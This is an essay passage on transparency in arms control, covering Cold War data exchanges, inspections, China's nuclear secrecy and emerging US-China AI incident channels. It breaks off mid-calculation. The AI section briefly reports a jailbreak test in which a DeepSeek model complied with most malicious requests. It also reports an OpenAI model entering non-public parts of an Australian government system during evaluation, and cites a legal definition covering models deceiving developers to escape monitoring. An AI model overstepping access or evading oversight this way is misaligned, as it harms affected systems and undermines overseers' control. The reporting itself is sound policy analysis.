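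A later agreement between Hungary and Romania is harder to explain. In March 1990 a clash between ethnic Hungarians and Romanians in the Transylvanian town of Tirgu Mures involved almost 20,000 people. Romania then proposed a bilateral Open Skies agreement with Hungary. Negotiators settled the main points in three days, and the governments signed in May 1991. Each country could fly over the other four times a year, for up to eight hours per flight, with seven days' notice. An army could hide a good deal in a week, so accepting the flights proved little about either country's intentions.

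Still, the Hungarian negotiator said the effect was "enormous", and an American official who worked on Open Skies told Lindley that the flights had calmed tensions, though neither man was a neutral judge. Lindley thinks the two countries gained the appearance of transparency as much as actual transparency, but that the appearance mattered. The flights received favourable press coverage, and both governments wanted to show foreign investors that the region was stable, and voters and investors may have needed less proof than a general staff would.

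Schelling wrote that rivals' common interest in avoiding war "does not depend on trust and good faith", and that pretending to trust each other could get in the way. Ancient despots who hated each other, for example, exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. The worst-case argument does not require trust either, because planners can use an inspected count of missiles even if they expect the worst of the government that supplied it.

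### Routine reports and the meaning of silence

A long series of declarations shows how much a rival's strength normally changes, as well as what it was on any one reporting day. Suppose a base reports, year after year, that about two missiles a month leave for maintenance. If the removals are independent, a month with eight or more should occur by chance about once in 76 years, so an analyst who saw one reported would have good reason to ask about it. Without the earlier reports, the analyst could not tell whether eight was unusual. In practice, crews often service missiles in batches, which would make busy months more common, but the earlier reports would show that too.

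A state's silence can also be informative, but only if it usually reports. Russia's failure to answer Ukraine's questions in February 2022 was only a modest warning because Russia had evaded such questions for years. The New START messages had been far more regular, but Washington learned little when they stopped because Putin had announced the suspension a week earlier.

North Korea is a better example. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It threatened to leave in 1993 and 1994, and did so in January 2003. Lindley argues that the threat helped to reveal North Korea's intentions and prompted other governments to respond. Those governments could not tell exactly what the threat meant, though, because North Korea may have been trying to gain leverage in negotiations. India, Israel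 and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so other governments had no such warning about their nuclear programmes.

Rivals can also establish what is normal without a treaty. In 1960 Schelling observed that American and Soviet bombers on patrol apparently stayed behind certain lines that their governments had never formally agreed on. Each side could probably tell if a bomber crossed one. He thought that unwritten limits had to be simple, and often all-or-nothing, so that both sides could recognise them. By the same reasoning, the Vienna Document's written rules have a weakness, because the 12,700 troops that Russia and Belarus announced for Zapad 2017 would have looked the same from outside as the 13,000 that required observers.

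### Contact between officials

Regular exchanges also give officials from both sides a reason to keep meeting, so they can deal with an unclear entry or an ambiguous rule before it becomes a public accusation. According to Lindley, SALT I's Standing Consultative Commission resolved six of eight issues that the United States raised in 1978. Outsiders know very little about how the commission worked, so it is hard to say how much the personal contact mattered.

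The commission's record did not protect it when relations worsened. The Carter administration told the Senate that every complaint about SALT I had been resolved, but many people disagreed. In 1983 the Senate voted 93 to 0 to demand a report on Soviet compliance with existing agreements. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one, and of encrypting its missile telemetry. In 1986 the United States said it would no longer observe the SALT limits.

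The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that New START's commission had to meet at least twice a year. The commission did not settle the dispute over converted American submarines and bombers, and it could not meet once Russia refused to attend. Washington and Moscow worked out their compromise over the Soviet navy's tanks outside the CFE Treaty's consultative group, which then recorded it. Working contact seems to help most with misunderstandings and technical problems, and it is much less useful when a government wants a dispute.

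### Lindley's case studies

Lindley wrote his book because many scholars and officials assumed that transparency reduces fear and miscalculation, but few had examined how it works in practice. He studied the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage crises after the Napoleonic Wars, and compared its first five crises with earlier diplomacy. He also studied four United Nations peacekeeping missions. In each case he checked whether the institution gave the rivals better information and traced what happened as a result.

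| Case | What the institution did | What Lindley found |
|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe, 1814 to the 1830s | Brought the great powers together during crises | Helped to end two crises peacefully and led to peaceful standoffs in two others, but sometimes raised tensions first |
| Cyprus | Patrolled a buffer zone and investigated incidents | Often too little to overcome deep suspicion, though information helped to make some offenders back down |
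| Golan Heights | Inspected limits on Israeli and Syrian forces | Added little, because both sides already knew a lot about each other and the inspections had gaps |
| Namibia | Monitored an election and explained it to voters | Calmed harmful rumours and helped to produce a turnout of 96 per cent |
| Cambodia | Organised an election and explained it to voters | Calmed rumours and helped to produce a turnout of 90 per cent, but the Khmer Rouge still refused to disarm |

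In Cambodia, some voters believed that the pencils in polling stations contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices to satellites. Such fears were widespread but not deeply held, and UN radio broadcasts, town meetings and puppet shows persuaded people that their votes would be secret. In Cyprus, by contrast, each side might see the other's soldiers repairing a fortification and suspect a forbidden upgrade, and a UN report often could not convince it otherwise.

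In one of the Concert's main successes, faster communication helped to prevent a war by conveying a threat rather than by calming anyone. In late 1814 Prussia claimed Saxony with Russian support, and people in Vienna talked of war. Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Prussia and Russia on 3 January 1815, and the British foreign secretary told the Tsar about it the next day. Russia then made Prussia back down.

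Lindley found few cases in which transparency did harm. During some of the Concert's crises, tensions rose as the powers learned how far apart they were. When Henry Kissinger mediated between Israel and Syria, he limited and slowed the information that passed between them, and Lindley thinks this almost certainly helped prevent deadlock or worse. Overall, Lindley found that transparency usually helped, but only moderately. It worked best in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where rivals have few other sources of information and some mistaken fears, but not fears so strong that new information cannot change them.

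These findings apply only partly to military data exchanges. Transparency worked best where an outside organisation explained elections to people who had little reliable news, which is very different from one nuclear power giving another a list of missiles. The Golan mission is the case most like an arms control treaty, and it added little. By the same logic, American and Soviet declarations should have mattered most for warheads, which satellites could not count.

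Lindley's shorter review of nuclear agreements mostly supports this. He thinks satellites and other national means provided most of what the superpowers knew about each other, and that treaties added little until the INF inspections of the late 1980s. He also found it very hard to document cases in which Open Skies flights changed a government's assessment of a threat, though Hungary and Romania were the one clear exception.

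He suspects that arms control agreements are symptoms of good relations as much as causes of them. His main evidence is the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in May 2002, which promised deep cuts in deployed warheads but had no verification rules. That example is weaker than it looks because the START I exchanges and inspections continued until 2009, so the two governments were still receiving each other's figures every six months when they agreed to the cuts.

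## When disclosure fails or does harm, and the conditions it needs

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to give each other the kind of information whose effects Lindley studied. Limiting arms by agreement would save both sides money, and a state that fears cheating could ask to send inspectors. But the paper argues that inspection is often the obstacle, because the access needed to confirm a country's compliance may also help its rival attack it.

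### Inspectors who see too much

In their model, one state can build up its arms in secret while another watches it. They can make a deal in which the first agrees not to build up and the second offers something in return. For the deal to work, the watching state must be likely enough to discover a secret build-up that the other will not risk one. But it must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack, or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has found.

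Suppose a country would gain 100 if a secret build-up worked and lose concessions worth 150 if it was discovered. Cheating has no expected gain once the chance of discovery, p, reaches 40 per cent, where 150p equals 100(1 − p). Suppose also that the deal is worth 30 to the watching state. The table gives invented figures for an open country, which keeps few other secrets at the sites inspectors want to see, and a closed country, which keeps many.

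| Access | Chance of discovering a build-up | Watching state's gain from exploiting what it learns: open country | The same gain: closed country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Inspections of declared sites | 50% | 10 | 45 |
| Inspections anywhere, at any time | 90% | 60 | 90 |

The open country can make a deal by admitting inspectors to its declared sites, but the closed country cannot, because satellites miss too much and any inspection gives its rival information that outweighs the value of the deal. If satellites alone had a 40 per cent chance of discovering a build-up, neither country would need inspectors. If inspections revealed only whether a country was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

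The amount of monitoring a deal needs also depends on what it limits. A total ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden warheads change the balance more when the rival has none. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a build-up but never reports one that did not happen. They accept that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to keep, since an honest state might suffer for them. The first American estimate of the missing Soviet weapons in 1990 was a false alarm.

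Their first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing UN inspectors. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam's officials discuss the danger of giving way to the inspectors. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

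This evidence explains the obstruction well. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That is less certain, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found other reasons to invade.

The great powers' arms control talks between the world wars are a clearer test, because the same governments managed to limit one kind of weapon but not others. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". The Washington and London naval treaties therefore limited large warships without inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Allied supervisors in Germany had shown that such checks could work, but Britain refused to be inspected. Its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", in the Admiralty's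 words, and if France had found this out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can get around the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. The two sides settled for less access, and the Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit the new procedures with making the treaty possible. The procedures helped, but Gorbachev also took office between the failed talks and the successful ones, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

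The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but this figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

The theory concerns limits on arms, but it also helps explain why the Vienna Document could work with only three inspections a year for each state. The document set no ceiling to enforce, so governments could choose a level of detail they felt safe disclosing. A neutral inspectorate could also solve the problem, if both sides trust it to report violations and nothing else. A government might not trust one, because intelligence services penetrated the UN teams in Iraq.

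### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Secrecy can also keep a weak country from arming. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows this with a game between a big power and a small one. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who always attacks; or an opportunist, who wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed. The small power does not know which type it faces. It decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes.

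Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader is a dove, 40 per cent an opportunist and 10 per cent a hawk. If inspections reveal everything, an unarmed country faces a 50 per cent chance of attack and an armed one only 10 per cent, which is a strong reason to arm. If the small power admits nobody, the big power cannot react to weapons it does not see, so they are useful only once an attack has begun. Say that a programme costs 10 and has an even chance of success, that an attack would cost the small power 60, and that weapons would save 50 of that. The programme is then worth its cost only if the chance of attack is at least:

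10 ÷ (0.5 × 50) = 40%

The small power ends up arming just often enough to keep the chance of attack at that level. If opportunists vary evenly in how eager they are to attack, the game gives these results:

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Small power starts a programme | 100% | 50% |
| Small power obtains weapons | 50% | 25% |
| Big power attacks | 30% | 40% |
| Small power's expected loss | 25.5 | 24 |

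Ambiguity halves the chance that the small power obtains weapons and leaves it slightly better off. The big power also gains if it dislikes an armed neighbour enough. But in this example ambiguity also makes war more likely, because most opportunists will risk attacking a country that has weapons only a quarter of the time. If weapons are cheap, the small power arms whether or not others can see its arsenal, so ambiguity deprives an opportunist of information without making the small power less likely to arm.

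The argument needs one more assumption to explain why a country that obtains weapons stays quiet about them. Baliga and Sjöström assume there is a small chance that its leader is dangerous enough to share them with terrorists. The big power would suspect this of any leader who revealed the weapons.

Coe and Vaynman give Saddam as an example. By one account they cite, he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. They dispute the usual version, in which he was bluffing to deter Iran, and cite research that found no evidence for it. The places where Iraq obstructed inspectors support their view, because a bluffer would have had as much reason to turn inspectors away from a laboratory as from a palace. Israel is a better example, since it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and doing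 so could bring sanctions or start a regional arms race.

The game fits a weak country that fears attack if its weakness becomes known. It applies poorly to the United States and Russia, because neither expected to be attacked for revealing that it had 1,400 deployed warheads instead of 1,500.

### Noise in a crisis

Too much information can also mislead. The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. Their 1999 article, summarised in the Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, found that openness often made the crisis worse.

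In 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics through the press, which gave most space to the most belligerent statements. Reports that Israelis disagreed about how to respond also led him to think he could safely prolong the crisis. He had so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed. In 1898, when Britain and France disputed control of the upper Nile, newspapers in both countries printed unauthorised opinions and played down conciliatory ones. The governments kept negotiating in secret, and France backed down.

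The trouble in both crises came from a mass of unofficial statements, whereas a data exchange supplies a single official figure in an agreed format. The objection is stronger against publishing the figures, because some American commentators who saw only New START's public totals misread the rise in Russia's warheads in 2016. Finel and Lord also chose cases that had already become crises, so their study cannot show how often openness prevents a crisis. They accept that transparency may be good overall, and Lord later wrote that it is, on balance, good for international politics.

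Lord also warned, in a later book quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, that military information may "encourage aggression by the strong against the weak". Chinese officials make much the same argument about their nuclear weapons.

### China's case for secrecy

Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, told a Russian newspaper that China is open about its doctrine of never using nuclear weapons first (*Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020). But a country with a small force that has promised not to strike first has to be able to survive an attack. Fu argued that China therefore needed some ambiguity about how many weapons it had, especially since the United States had a much larger arsenal, was building missile defences and would not rule out striking first.

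Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls the effect "first strike uncertainty", meaning an attacker's doubt about whether it can destroy every missile before any can hit back. Suppose that a country has 20 missiles, and that an attacker who has found them all has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

If the attacker thinks there is an even chance that a few more missiles are hidden where it cannot reach them, this figure falls to about 33 per cent. A truthful and believable declaration of 20 missiles would bring it back to 67 per cent, even if the declaration gave no locations. This explains why China has withheld both its total and its missile sites, while the United States and Russia, with many more missiles, could exchange both.

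Concealment has worked in war. Wu notes that allied forces made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, without evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. But he warns that uncertainty may be too low to deter anyone, and thinks a country needs mobile or well-hidden missiles before its enemies will take the risk seriously. The Diplomat's *China’s Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (2014) adds that secrecy helped make up for the limited damage China's few long-range missiles could do, because an enemy could not be sure how few there were.

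The argument for secrecy was strong for a force of 20 missiles, but it weakens as the force grows. An attacker that had found all of 300 missiles, and had the same 98 per cent chance of destroying each, would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying them all. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, and *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports SIPRI's estimate of 620. China could now disclose a total at much less risk than in 1990, though perhaps not the positions of its mobile missiles. Better American missile defences do mean that more Chinese missiles have to survive, but that is a reason for a larger force more than for a secret one.

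Secrecy also has a drawback, which Fu's interview illustrates. When the interviewer asked about American suggestions that China might already have 1,000 warheads, Fu pointed out that the Pentagon's own estimate was in the low 200s, but he declined to confirm any number. An American planner who wanted to assume the worst had no official Chinese figure to contradict the higher estimate. Klotz (2013) had already observed that China mattered more than any other country when American and Russian planners considered further cuts.

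The growth of China's arsenal has made its intentions harder to read. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, writes that in November 2025 Beijing repeated that it keeps its force at the minimum its security requires, while American intelligence reported missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, says the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. Many in Washington think China is rushing to match the United States, but Zhang argues from Chinese sources that Beijing has always sized its force according to whom it sees as its main adversary. Declaring the arsenal's current size could not settle that disagreement, because both sides accept roughly the same numbers. A declared plan for 2035 would help more, provided other governments believed it.

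### Does calm come first?

Disclosure may be mainly a result of good relations, whereas the arguments so far all assume that it has effects of its own, good or bad. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that we have to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before we ask how they could verify an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their aims. If that doubt is justified, only rivals who hardly need agreements can reach them. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, suggests that calm and disclosure had another common cause, which is that Washington and Moscow used arms control to protect their joint dominance of world politics.

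The best evidence comes from periods when relations and data exchange moved in different directions.

| Period | Relations | Data exchange | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, START I and CFE, 1987–91 | Improving quickly | Began | Deep cuts |
| CFE, 2007–11 | Poor, with a war in Georgia in 2008 | Russia stopped; NATO's members continued | Russia increased its forces in the Caucasus |
| New START, 2014–20 | Much worse after Russia seized Crimea | Continued | Both countries met the treaty's limits in 2018 |
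| New START, 2023–26 | Worse still, with a war in Ukraine | Stopped | No large Russian breach; possibly a small one |

From 2014 to 2020, Washington and Moscow kept sending notifications at the usual rate while imposing sanctions on each other. This rules out the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, that rivals exchange data only while they get on. But the two countries had agreed to the notifications in 2010, when relations were good, and it is easier to keep a working system going than to start one. Good relations may therefore be necessary to start an exchange but not to continue it.

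Comparing those years with the period after 2023 reveals little about whether the data restrained either country, because neither built up its arsenal quickly in either period. A rapid buildup may have been prevented by binding limits in the first period, and by Russia's promise to respect those limits, combined with continued satellite monitoring, in the second.

Even without these complications, one quiet period would prove little. Suppose that a large build-up has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any three years with data exchange. Someone who thinks the exchange matters might put the chance at 20 per cent without it, while a sceptic would keep it at 10. Three years without data and without a build-up are then 80 per cent likely on one view and 90 per cent on the other. A person who began undecided should lower the chance that the exchange matters from 50 per cent to:

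0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

It would take about twenty such periods to make the sceptic's view ten times as likely, and there has been only one. Even Wolfsthal (2020), who favours arms control, writes in *Why Arms Control?* that Cold War agreements "arguably" kept the nuclear competition from getting worse, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

The cases show that exchanging data cannot stop a government that has decided on war. Russia gave other states its annual figures under the Vienna Document both before it seized Crimea and before it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

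New START's exchange continued as relations worsened after 2014, partly because both governments kept nuclear arms separate from their other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this practice has probably ended. In 2023 Ryabkov rejected what he called compartmentalisation, in which Washington picked the issues that interested it and set aside the rest. China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Arms Control Today notes that the United States had done something similar when it ended its strategic dialogue with Moscow because of the invasion of Ukraine. Any new exchange will probably depend more on the overall relationship between its parties than New START's did.

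### Seven conditions

The exchanges that worked had several things in common, and those that failed usually lacked at least one of them:

1. Both sides count the same unit in the same way.
2. The thing they count changes slowly compared with how often they report it.
3. Each side has its own means of checking the figures.
4. The data does not itself strengthen the rival or expose a weakness.
5. The exchange is worth a comparable amount to both sides.
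6. Each government controls what it reports.
7. A standing body deals with disputes.

The first four conditions seem necessary, in that no exchange worked well for long without them. The other three helped, but the record is too short to be sure that an exchange could always do without them.

The failure to limit air forces between the wars shows why a common unit is necessary. Factories that made airliners could soon make bombers, and American officials ruled out limits because nobody could separate a civilian aircraft industry from a military one. Reservists caused the same difficulty for armies, since the British considered any German man of military age a potential soldier. The unit does not have to be accurate. START I's counting rules attributed to the United States almost three times as many deployed warheads as it had, but both sides knew the rules and could use the number.

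Battleships are the clearest case of slow change. If a ship takes three years to build, even a yearly report will show it at least twice before it can fight. States can handle faster changes by reporting more often, as the United States and Russia did when they agreed to report a missile's movement within five days, but no reporting interval was short enough for Russia's unannounced exercises.

Disclosure can fail without independent checks. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on states to report on themselves and has no formal inspection process. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the convention until defectors exposed it. Independent checks can come from sources other than inspectors, such as the spies and newspapers relied on under the naval treaties.

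Britain's empty stores are the clearest example of data that would have exposed a weakness. The United States similarly feared in the same period that Japan would learn too much from inspections about American defences in the Philippines. This condition is a matter of degree, because every useful declaration gives something away. Governments agreed to list their barracks under the CFE Treaty because they gained more from their neighbours' lists than they lost by sharing their own.

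China's refusal to join the American and Russian talks in 2020 illustrates the need for comparable value. Fu attributed the refusal to the "huge disparity" between the arsenals. Six years later, the American official DiNanno said that extending New START "would not have been beneficial for the United States", in part because the treaty left out the Chinese build-up (Cook 2026, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*). Each side has to gain something, but the gains need not match. NATO's members, for example, sent Russia their CFE data for almost four years after Russia had stopped sending its own.

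Government control mattered in the Soviet Union in the 1980s. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country, and overruled them. The state could then report whatever its leaders had agreed to. No past exchange really tests what happens without government control, because governments own their missiles and tanks and can order officers to count them. Classifying this condition as helpful but not necessary is therefore the least certain of the seven classifications.

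Under START I, a joint commission met confidentially several times a year, and Wasil and colleagues report that it and other diplomatic channels resolved the disputes that arose. New START's commission had a similar role but did not meet after October 2021. The two countries kept exchanging data for another sixteen months, during which the United States formally accused Russia of a violation for the first time since the treaty took effect.

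An exchange can end even when the conditions are met. Putin stopped Russia's New START data exchange in February 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, even though the two sides still agreed on what a warhead was, missiles still took years to build, and American satellites still passed over the silos.

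## What AI rivals have agreed to tell each other so far, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials also expect the two governments to compare how they test new models. Neither has agreed to give the other its test results, which would be the closest equivalent to the figures that the United States and Russia exchanged under New START.

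### Four things a government could share

An AI evaluation produces a score or a judgement about what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, to test whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks, a laboratory might build 100 practice networks, hide a file in each, and count how many files the model retrieves.

The count depends partly on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of getting into each network on a single attempt, it will retrieve about 20 files. If the testers allow ten attempts, and each has the same independent chance, the model's chance of getting into a given network becomes:

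1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The same model can therefore score about 20 or about 89 on the same test. The real gain would usually be smaller, because a model that fails because it lacks a skill tends to fail again. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a visual puzzle test, reported that OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7 per cent of the puzzles within a set budget and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing.

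A government could share four different things about such a test:

| What it shares | In the hacking example | Closest military equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How to build the practice networks and how many attempts to allow | Rules for what counts as a tank |
| Test results | The model retrieved 89 of the 100 files | Data exchange |
| Incident warnings | During the test, the model got into a real company's network | Notification |
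| Access to the model | The other side's experts run the test themselves | On-site inspection |

Two governments could agree on every detail of how to run the hacking test without sharing any model's results. Similarly, the CFE negotiators could have agreed on a list of tank types without requiring countries to declare any tanks.

### What a rival can already read

Companies publish a good deal of this information anyway. When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card or model card, a document that describes the company's tests and their results.

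Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a trial in which people tried to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and those who also had the model averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out a serious risk and released the model with stronger safeguards. A foreign government could read all of this without giving anything in return.

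However, the company that writes a system card chooses the tests and how hard to push the model. It normally publishes the card only when it releases the model, so a rival learns little about stronger models the company has not yet released.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this disclosure mandatory. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may leave out details to protect trade secrets or national security.

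Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public has no right to see these reports, so a rival can read the test summaries but not the incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

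China publishes more about its methods than its results. Since 2023 companies have had to complete a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. A technical standard from February 2024 required them to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and to get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those they sampled. Most of the risks it listed concerned banned political content, discrimination and privacy, not weapons or hacking. Chinese companies have generally published less than American ones about tests for weapons and hacking risks.

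The United States and China have also tested each other's models without an agreement. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published risk tests of Chinese and American models. In September the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was far ahead, which shows how a rival may use such results.

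### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Before 2026 the United States and China had agreed only on general statements about AI, none of which required either government to tell the other anything about its models. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union called for safety testing and more openness from developers. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 without announcing any agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

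The talks resumed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 with a narrower aim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

By September the Americans wanted to cover more than misuse by such groups. On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating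 to AI". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and by 21 September Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

It accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" and a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November.

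The two accounts match except in the name of the technology, so there is little doubt that both governments agreed to create the channel. The governments seem to have left the details for later. On 3 October, a week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose.

Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", he said in the prepared text, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to the summary of the Treasury text in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants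 to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

"Best practices" are methods, and nothing in these remarks commits either country to reveal how a particular model scored. Even the exchange of methods was only an American expectation. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's report of Bessent's speech, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), also did not mention testing and referred to the dialogue only in general terms.

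Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without a human. AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covers neither the incident channel nor testing methods. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement on military decisions would work.

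By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the channel was open or that the two had exchanged any testing methods. It is also unclear whether the promised November round was the leaders' meeting or a separate one between officials.

Some American officials also want to limit what the dialogue can become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This objection need not prevent an exchange of warnings, which would leave each government free to regulate its own companies, but it would make a joint inspectorate hard to accept.

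### What the incident channel still lacks

The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert. The 1988 U.S.-Soviet agreement on missile launches, by contrast, specified what each side had to report, how early, and through which office.

A June 2026 incident shows why the threshold matters. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington may not have had to tell Beijing, because the model did no known harm to China. But it did enter a foreign government's system during a test, and the next model might enter a Chinese one.

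California's law at least defines a reportable incident, which gives negotiators a starting point. The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or by loss of control over one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring. The Australian case would probably not qualify. A channel that used this definition would carry few messages, and some would arrive only after people had been hurt. With a much lower threshold, officials would have to sort through many minor failures, and companies would worry about revealing their models' weaknesses to a rival.

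The American description of the channel is also narrow, because Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's own models. If criminals download a Chinese model and use it against an American hospital, Washington may find out about the attack before Beijing does. An alert from Washington would be about China's model, which the wording does not clearly cover.

Staffing is another problem. Bessent is a finance minister, and China's commerce ministry said the September talks took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Finance and trade officials can negotiate a channel, but someone has to answer it at any hour and know which technical expert to call. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had duty officers and printed forms for this purpose. China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a memorandum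 on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but neither has said whether the military would handle AI alerts.

The US government may also learn of an incident too late to warn China promptly. The companies run the models, and California law normally gives them 15 days to report an incident to a state office. A prompt warning would therefore depend on a company telling the federal government much sooner than it must tell the state.

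That delay could do harm once both sides rely on the channel. Suppose that China detects an intrusion into its electricity grid from an American AI system, and that its officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of a deliberate attack and a 90 per cent chance of an accident. They expect Washington to send an alert after 80 per cent of accidents. They also think that an attacker would send a false alert 40 per cent of the time, as cover. If an alert arrives, the chance of an attack falls to:

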